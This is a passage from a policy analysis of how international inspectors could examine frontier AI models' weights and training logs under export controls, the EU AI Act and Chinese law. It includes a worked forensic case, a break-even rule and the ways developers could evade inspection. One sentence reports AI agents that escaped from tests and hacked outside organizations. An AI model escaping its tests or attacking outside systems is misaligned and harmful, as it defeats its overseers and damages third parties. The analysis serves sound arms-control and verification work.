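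A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

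The legal basis is doubtful. The letter relied partly on a power over emerging technologies and partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A bill to let the department regulate remote access was also pending in Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department didn't yet have that power. The controls were then lifted, which left the question unresolved.

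Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the department wanted to restrict how these models could help an attacker and did not claim general authority over AI models. On that reading, forensic work should be easier to license than ordinary use, because a descent test in an enclave returns one number and no attack code. Letting an examiner chat freely with a model that has no safety filters is a much bigger concern.

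### The September request and its reported reversal

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The government wanted American systems to be secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

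This was a request with no license requirement behind it, and it affected a close ally whose testers had worked with the same companies for years. Inspectors from a rival state could hardly expect better treatment. Timing would also be a problem, because an agreement that lets examiners study checkpoints during training requires access long before release, when the White House wanted foreigners kept out.

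On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The president's representatives and the two companies gave Reuters no immediate comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

| US action in 2026 | What it covered | Custody abroad | On site or in a jointly guarded cluster | Remotely or in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
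| June 12 letter | Weights and use of two models | License to send the copy | License for every foreign examiner | License, even to ask a question |
| June 30 withdrawal | Weights and use of the same models | No special license, but a new letter could restrict a copy already abroad | No special license, but a new letter could end a visit | No special license, but a new letter could cut the connection |
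| September request | Sharing new models with the British institute, in any form | Wait for US review | Wait for US review | Wait for US review |
| October reversal, as reported | Early testing by the British institute | No sign that it extends to copies | Open to British testers | Open to British testers |

Custody has the advantage of needing the home state's consent only once, when the copy leaves the country. A later order might make the examination illegal under American law, but it couldn't switch off machines in another country. A visit needs consent each day, and a remote test needs it for each program. A cautious government is least likely to agree to custody because it couldn't stop the examination by withdrawing consent later.

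### An unpublished release framework

An executive order of June 2 created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. CBS News reported in September that the administration had finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still an open question in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

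The order disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government created one anyway. Its main evidence, besides the June letter, is that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it broadly only after getting approval. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI itself announced that it limited the release at the government's request.

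The secrecy may be worse for an inspecting body than a strict rule, because the body could negotiate an exception to a published ban on sharing. A developer can now tell examiners that the framework forbids their visit, and they have no way to check. If the examination had to wait for the US review and both took their full time, the results would come after 58 days.

Models with public weights largely escape these problems because anyone can download them. The administration also left them outside the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This matters most for China, because many of its best-known models have public weights. An American examiner can test whether such a model was derived from another without China's consent. But the examiner can't tell from the weights how much compute or data went into the model, so seeing the logs still requires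 China's consent.

### The European Union's power to demand access

The EU has gone furthest in giving a public authority the right to examine other countries' models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, if other information isn't enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission may request access through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*).

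That wording doesn't mention weights, but the rules for applying it do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to weights, source code and the machines that host the model, and allows examiners to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access can be as broad as that of the developer's employees. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission may take a copy away.

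The Commission can also order a developer to stop logging what the examiners do. This would keep tests secret, which is difficult when examiners work at the developer's site or through its interface. But it would also remove the record the developer would use to catch an examiner stealing its weights.

Outside experts can do the work, and the Commission may keep a standing list of them. It must consider an expert's security arrangements and ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but the Commission decides. Nationality is not a listed ground for objection, and neither the expert's government nor the developer's has a vote.

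A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion. But this power works through access to the European market and doesn't bind the home state. If Washington again imposed controls like those of June and the Commission demanded the weights of a covered model, the developer would have to choose between a European fine and a breach of American export law, and the regulation has no provision for that conflict.

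The Commission hasn't yet used these powers in a way that would settle such questions. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked outside organizations. As of December 6, it was still assessing the replies and had opened no formal investigation, though one could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally. If it doesn't, a developer might avoid forensic inspection by never releasing the model.

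### China's rules and its position on oversight

China has legal tools like the American ones. Its 2020 Export Control Law applies when controlled items cross the border and when Chinese citizens or organizations provide them to foreigners. That year, the government also added some AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including systems that recommend content based on user data. The United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok at the time, and the change meant that the app's recommendation algorithm needed Beijing's approval to leave the country.

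The logs and training data would raise a separate problem. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement agency without official approval. A treaty's inspecting body may not count as either, but a developer would be reckless to hand over its records before the government had ruled on whether the law applies. Examiners could therefore get the weights of a published Chinese model in an afternoon but wait months for the records showing how much compute was used to train it.

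China's diplomats sound more open to international oversight than America's. Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reports that they describe the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. But China's UN ambassador said in 2024 that the country "firmly opposes" imposing a few countries' rules on others, according to China Daily (2024).

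These statements support UN oversight, but none commits China to letting foreign engineers run programs on a Chinese company's weights. They do suggest that China would reject an inspecting body with American rules and staff, and might take one more seriously if China had helped write the procedures.

### Licenses that don't need renewing

An agreement could deal with export law through a standing exemption for its inspectors. The United States already has a license exception, known as GOV, that lets companies send items to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspection work under other treaties without applying for a license each time. An AI version would have to state that it covers weights, logs, source code and remote use, and that showing any of them to a listed examiner isn't a deemed export. The June 26 letter is a smaller precedent, since it exempted the foreign employees of approved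 organizations two weeks after the original order.

An exemption fits the American position better than most tools because it gives no foreign body any authority over the United States. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. The US government would write the exemption, choose who benefits and enforce it.

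Other countries would have trouble relying on the exemption if it existed only in Commerce Department regulations, because the department could narrow it as quickly as it acted in June. Some European lawmakers called that episode a "kill switch", and Brookings describes how it added to other governments' ambitions for AI they control themselves. Congress could instead put the exemption in a statute that requires 30 days' notice before any suspension and protects examinations already under way.

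Even a statute would probably contain an escape clause. The 1998 law that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and Congress is unlikely to pass an AI statute without a similar power. Negotiators would do better to assume that the home state can always refuse, and concentrate on making refusal slow, public and damaging to the state that refuses.

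### Agreed inspectors and the right to refuse them

A list of approved examiners lets states settle objections to individuals while nobody is under suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state receives the names of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them. Once the state is notified of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. An AI agreement could attach the export exemption to its own list of examiners, so that accepting an examiner also settles the deemed-export question for that person.

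States can abuse the right to refuse examiners. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's head said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. An AI examination would be easier to obstruct this way, because so few people have the necessary skills. If the body proposes 40 people, of whom six can run a trillion-weight model on a cluster, a home state allowed ten refusals could reject all six.

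The agreement could therefore set the limit separately for each skill, for example no more than a third of the cluster engineers. The home state will object that this may force it to admit someone it believes to be a spy. The agreement could let it reject such a person at any time, provided it accepts a replacement with the same skill within 48 hours. After American intelligence agencies used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy, no state will give up that right altogether.

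### Which nationalities should be on the team

A rival state will trust the findings more if its own citizens take part in the analysis, but they are the people the home state least wants near the weights. Treaty texts handle this conflict in opposite ways. The nuclear test ban treaty, which isn't in force, bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. The MIRI draft requires inspectors representing both the United States and China to be present before a supervised training run.

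The forensic work could be divided so that examiners from third countries handle the weights and logs. The rival state's engineers could help write the tests, check them on public models and watch the signed results come out, without seeing the internals of the model under examination. They would know that the tests work and that they ran on the committed file, but they would have to trust the third-country examiners about anything unexpected.

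The United States would object that third countries also want the secrets. The September request treated Britain as a country that should wait its turn, and many governments now hope to build their own leading models. A jointly guarded cluster reduces the risk because the inspected side searches everyone who leaves, regardless of nationality. An enclave reduces it further if the examiners receive only short verdicts.

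### Obligations that are equal in practice

Reciprocity may be the best answer to the claim that inspection means foreign control. On September 23, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes a similar speech in 2025, in which he rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control. But around the time of his second speech, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. The administration seems to object mainly to international institutions with authority over AI, and less to deals with a rival.

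A bilateral agreement could therefore give each country the same access it grants, with an international body doing the technical work under contract to both. Opponents would find it harder to describe such an agreement as a globalist scheme. But it would exclude all other countries, including those in Europe, and they might then refuse to host clusters or supply the third-country examiners.

The same words can also produce an unequal exchange. If American developers keep their weights secret and Chinese developers publish many of theirs, a rule requiring both sides to open their weights to examiners gives the United States little it couldn't download. The United States would gain more from equal access to training logs, chip records and unpublished checkpoints. An American negotiator could reasonably insist on that access before discussing weights.

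Both states will also want an exception for national security. The US agreement that gives the IAEA wider access excludes activities of direct national security significance. A similar exception could leave an AI agreement with nothing to cover, since armies and intelligence agencies use the same models as everyone else, and the director of the CIA compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons in June. The exception should protect military prompts, outputs and add-on training, but not a general-purpose model merely because a ministry uses it.

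### When the home state says no

If a state refuses access anyway, the agreement needs a procedure that works within days:

1. The state identifies in writing the person, file or program it refuses, gives a reason and offers another way to answer the forensic question, as managed access requires.
2. Both sides hash the weights, logs and checkpoints and seal copies on site, so that the delay can't be used to alter evidence. The examination clock stops.
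3. A panel of five people, whom both states cleared in advance, hears the dispute in private and rules within five business days on whether the refusal has a real security reason and whether the alternative would be good enough.
4. If the state still refuses after losing, the inspecting body reports the declaration as unverified. The other state may then withhold the same kind of access until the dispute ends.

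The panel never orders a state to grant access, and an arrangement without such orders is probably the most the United States would accept at present. The panel's power comes from the last step, which penalizes refusal. If the United States blocks a descent test on an American model, it loses the right to run one on a Chinese model. This penalty is weak against a state that has more to hide than to learn, and retaliation could spread until neither side inspects anything. Limiting retaliation to the same kind of access, for a fixed period, would slow the escalation.

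For challenge inspections, the voting rule matters as much as the panel. The MIRI draft's consensus rule gives the United States and China a veto, while the test ban treaty requires 30 of 51 votes to approve an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 of 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

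The United States accepted such a rule when it joined that convention in 1997, though the president kept the right to refuse. The current administration would probably reject the same rule for AI. A first agreement might start with a few examinations that both governments schedule in advance, with no votes on accusations. Challenge inspections could wait until each side has seen how the other responds to inconvenient requests from an examiner.

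## Choosing an arrangement: one case worked through

One such request might follow a developer's declaration that it trained the reference model from random weights with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has a trillion weights but uses only 30 billion of them for each token, so by the usual formula that compute would cover about 2.8 trillion tokens. Outside testers find that the model performs as well as others trained with several times as much compute. The developer attributes this to better data. The inspecting body suspects that the developer trained the model for longer than it declared or started from an undisclosed older model.

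Starting from an older model would break the MIRI draft's limits, and so would training from scratch on more than about 5.6 trillion tokens. The home state will allow tests in an enclave but opposes any transfer of the weights.

### The arrangements side by side

The ratings below are judgments about this case, and the costs use the earlier assumed price of $40,000 a chip.

| | Transfer to the inspecting body | Developer's own room | Remote enclave | Jointly guarded cluster |
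|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic depth | Any test, repeatable later | Any test, but escorts see it | Fixed tests; each new one needs approval | Any test during the visit |
| Weight theft | High: a full copy leaves the country | Low: the weights stay put | Low if the developer keeps the server | Low if the outer room is secure |
| Leaked secrets | High if the logs go too | Medium: examiners remember what they see | Low if only short verdicts leave | Medium: examiners remember what they see |
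| Tampering by the inspected side | Low once the hash matches | High: the developer owns the machines | Medium: the server's owner might forge an attestation | Low, apart from backdoored chips |
| Home state's consent | Refused | Not yet requested | Given | Not yet requested |
| Cost | $4.8 million in chips, nearly $7 million a year in staff | Travel and staff time | $0.6 million in chips | $6.4 million in chips, plus the building and two sets of guards |
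| Readiness in 2026 | No vault could stop a top cyber power | Possible, but no body has a right to enter | Pilots on one chip, none of them forensic | Nobody has built one |

A transfer would help most in investigating the suspected hidden ancestor, because the examiners could try one comparison after another. It would help much less in investigating the suspected extra compute, because that depends on the training records. Given the same logs and checkpoints, examiners in a jointly guarded cluster could run every test they could run in a vault. The vault's remaining advantages are that the examiners can hide their tests from the developer and return to the file later.

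Whether enclaves are ready to use depends on who might attack them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing enclaves probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on them if a great power tries hard to break in. The reference model is a commercial product that great powers would want. But if the developer keeps the server, a forged result is a bigger worry than theft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though labor-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. Inspectors could therefore already check the seals on an enclave server, which would make forgery harder.

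### A break-even rule

A transfer beats the enclave only if the added chance of detection, multiplied by the value of detecting a violation, exceeds the added chance of theft, multiplied by the loss from theft:

(d₁ − d₂) × V > (t₁ − t₂) × L

Here d₁ and d₂ are the chances of detecting a violation with a transfer and with the enclave, t₁ and t₂ are the corresponding chances of theft, V is the value of detecting a violation, and L is the loss from theft. Suppose a transfer detects 90% of violations and the enclave 70%, and the chances of theft are 5% and 1%. Then the transfer is better only if 0.20 × V exceeds 0.04 × L, which means that detecting a violation must be worth more than a fifth of the loss from theft.

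All four percentages are assumptions. The 5% is about the risk of keeping a copy for six months in a vault with a 10% chance of robbery a year. Deleting the copy sooner would reduce that risk, but an insider could copy the file on the first day. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Detection: transfer, enclave | Theft: transfer, enclave | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
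| Starting case | 90%, 70% | 5%, 1% | 0.20 × L |
| The developer used a disguise that the fixed tests miss | 90%, 40% | 5%, 1% | 0.08 × L |
| The fixed tests are better | 90%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0.80 × L |
| A determined state attacks the vault | 90%, 70% | 20%, 1% | 0.95 × L |
| Better tests and a determined attacker | 90%, 85% | 20%, 1% | 3.80 × L |

The threshold varies by a factor of almost fifty across plausible inputs, so the rule is unsuited to producing a precise answer, but it shows which estimates matter. Improving the enclave's tests weakens the case for a transfer as much as quadrupling the added risk of theft.

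The jointly guarded cluster weakens that case too. Suppose it detects 85% of violations with a 2% chance of theft. Moving from the enclave to the cluster is then worthwhile if detecting a violation is worth more than a fifteenth of the loss from a theft. Moving from the cluster to a transfer is worthwhile only if detection is worth more than three fifths of that loss. Comparing a transfer only with the enclave therefore credits the transfer with gains that the cluster could provide at less risk.

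### What the rule leaves out

The detection rates apply only if the developer cheated, but a thief can steal an honest developer's weights too. If the inspecting body thinks there is a 25% chance of a violation, detecting one in the starting case would have to be worth four fifths of the loss, up from one fifth. At 10%, it would have to be worth twice the loss.

The rule also doesn't account for false accusations. Suppose 25 of 100 developers cheated, and the body examines all 100 with tests that catch 70% of cheaters and wrongly flag 3% of honest developers. It would make about 20 accusations, about two of them false.

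Consent matters even more in this case. If the body insists on a transfer and the home state refuses, nobody examines the model. With a 50% chance of consent, insisting on a transfer would detect 45% of violations overall, compared with 70% for an enclave that the home state has already accepted. Insisting on a transfer would detect more violations only if the chance of consent exceeded 78%.

V and L also differ between the parties, because the rival state gains most from detection while the developer and its home state lose most from theft. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats transparency and security as separate requirements. A transfer could pass the break-even rule by a wide margin and still fail the security requirement, in which case the home state would not agree to it.

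Deterrence can make the extra detection unnecessary. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an example in which a country gets 2.5 units of value from complying with a pause in AI development, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection, p, satisfies:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p < 2.5

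This requires a p of about 32%, so the enclave's 70% would already be enough and a transfer would add nothing. But Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. If undetected cheating were worth 10 units instead, deterrence would require 83%, which a transfer would reach but the enclave would not. A country that cheated at the 32% threshold would still succeed 68% of the time.

### Starting with fixed tests in an enclave

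The inspecting body can begin before it settles these estimates. It could start with the access the home state has accepted and ask for more only if the results are ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose escalating in this way, beginning with a request for clarification. They note that arms-control scholars have found permanent commissions of experts useful for settling such questions before they become disputes.

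A credible discrepancy, such as the unexpectedly good performance in this case, would trigger the request. At the same time, two inspectors would hash and seal the developer's files on site. If the developer didn't explain the discrepancy within five business days, the enclave tests would begin.

The examiners first need a list of possible ancestors. Comparing the models' outputs can help them decide which to include. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that placed each distilled model it tested in a small group of relatives but had difficulty identifying the exact parent. That is good enough for this step. Suppose the list contains 200 models, including every older model that the developer admits to owning.

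The approved programs should include more than one kind of comparison, because a developer can change a model's shape as well as shuffle its units. The public model Solar-10.7B, for example, reuses the weights of Mistral-7B but has 48 layers instead of 32. *FNF* (2026) reports that a standard similarity measure missed this relationship, while a fingerprint based on how the networks function detected it. The shuffle-proof test from Zhu and colleagues would be another good choice.

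With 200 comparisons, the threshold for a match has to be strict. If the examiners accepted any result with a p-value below one in a thousand, an unrelated model would have an 18% chance of matching something on the list. At one in a million, the chance would be about 0.02%. The examiners would treat results between the two thresholds as ambiguous.

To check the declared compute, a program in the enclave could add up the tokens in the sealed logs and compare the total with records from the chips. If the developer used 1,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, the declared run should have taken about 14.5 days. Suppose no ancestor matches, but the power records show the chips were busy for 40 days. That is enough time for 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. The developer says it spent the other 25 days on failed experiments.

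No further test of the finished weights would settle that. The agreement should therefore list in advance what moves an examination to the cluster: an ambiguous match, a gap of more than 10% between the logs and the chip records, a broken seal, a second unexplained shutdown, or a refusal to run a listed test. A clear match should also move the examination there, so that the examiners can rule out an error before anyone accuses a state.

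### Moving to a jointly guarded cluster

In the cluster, the examiners can write new programs and repeat parts of the training. They would begin by repeating the first of the run's 1,000 segments, from the declared random numbers to the first checkpoint. This takes about three hours on 120 chips. If the result matches that checkpoint, the developer did not begin with a hidden ancestor. The developer could still have spliced one in later, so the examiners would also check the whole series of checkpoints for sudden jumps and repeat 20 randomly chosen segments, which takes about 60 hours.

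Investigating the missing 25 days requires people as well as programs. Harack and colleagues suggest calling in human assessors when automated tests show that something is wrong. They doubt that people could find much in a huge file beyond what software would find, but people can make sense of smaller objects, which in this case would be job records and training code. Each assessor would send out one bit per judgment, enough for "consistent" or "not consistent". Since nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, Harack and colleagues suggest restrictions such as a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years afterward.

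If one bit isn't enough, Baker and colleagues would let the two sides agree to release more. Because small files can hold valuable secrets, any increase should apply to one disputed finding, not the whole examination.

If the segments match and the job records show 25 days of abandoned experiments, the inspecting body can close the case, provided that the agreement doesn't count them toward the limit. If the records are missing, the body should report the compute as unverified. Missing records don't prove a violation, but a developer that knew it had to keep them would need a good explanation for their absence.

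Nobody could carry out this stage in 2026. Harack and colleagues think that work on a neutral data center for verification could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to its security problems. Cankaya and colleagues have only a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic. Until a cluster exists, the examiners would have to use the developer's own room and check its calculations on a laptop.

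They could also talk to the staff. Scher and Thiergart expect low-tech methods to be critical if states need verification soon. In a scheme from Baker and colleagues, the developer regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the inspecting body secures. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so nobody can tell who reported something. Someone who worked on a secret 25-day training run might report it there without putting the weights at risk.

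Future training runs could leave better evidence. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the developer takes quick fingerprints of a model's behavior during training, and examiners occasionally ask the developer to replay part of the run. The largest model tested had two billion weights, one five-hundredth of the reference model's total.

### Transferring the weights only by special decision

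A transfer should require a separate decision for each case, and the request should name a test that the cluster cannot perform. One example is a comparison of two models whose home states each refuse to admit the other's model. Another is a test for which two kinds of chip in the cluster keep producing different results and nobody can find the fault.

The decision should require the agreement of the home state and a large majority of the other members. The copy would be encrypted and temporary, and the body would have to show that the transfer passes the break-even rule against both the enclave and the cluster. The present case wouldn't qualify, because the open question is what the chips did for 25 days, and the body can't determine that from the weights.

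If the home state still refuses, Baker and colleagues suggest two other ways to apply pressure. The body could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation, or the members could impose a partial penalty. A pause would be expensive, and they would reserve it for extreme cases, but the developer could recover from it more easily than from the theft of its weights, which could never be recalled. A partial penalty would also deter a developer from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish on their own.

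### How a developer could exploit the delay

Harack and colleagues observe that the inspecting side generally wants short delays and the inspected side longer ones. An honest developer may want time to protect its secrets, but a dishonest one can use that time to destroy evidence, finish its next model or train that model to pass the tests the developer has just seen. Hashing and sealing the files at the start addresses only the destruction of evidence.

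The stages can easily take months. Suppose the enclave tests take 28 days, a dispute panel 7, preparing the cluster 60 and the work in the cluster another 28. In sequence, they take 123 days, or about four months. In Gan's example, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it breaks a pause at the start, but only 5.7 months if it breaks it two years in, because it has more chips by then. In the later case, four months of escalation would leave the leader less than two months to respond, even if suspicion arose on the first day.

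Preparing the cluster while the enclave tests are running would cut the total to 88 days. The agreement could also bar the developer from releasing a successor model until the case closes. For new models, Harack and colleagues describe a stronger incentive, in which both sides encrypt the weights as they leave the training cluster and the developer can't use them until verification is complete. The developer would then lose money every day it stalled. The home state would probably object that this lets foreigners hold back its best model, so the inspecting body would need a deadline for releasing its key.

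### Signs that the process is failing

Some warning signs are visible before anyone discovers a major violation:

- The examiners miss test cases. The inspecting body should regularly submit models with known histories under false names, and if it catches 40% of the disguised ones, it can't go on assuming 70%.
- Most examinations end as ambiguous, or the members grant nearly every request for more time.
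- Ambiguous results lead to the cluster for one country's developers but not for another's.
- Examiners leave for AI companies, or one developer's unpublished methods turn up at a competitor soon after an examination.
- Requests for a transfer become routine, which suggests that the enclave and cluster can't answer the questions that matter.

A long period without findings is harder to interpret, because it could mean that everyone is complying or that the tests don't work. The disguised test cases help tell these apart.

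Obstruction is also an unreliable sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, and that the resulting doubts contributed to the 2003 war. When a home state refuses a test, the inspecting body could offer another that lets inspectors answer the same question but reveals less. A state that fears espionage has reason to accept, so repeated refusals would be more suspicious than the original objection.
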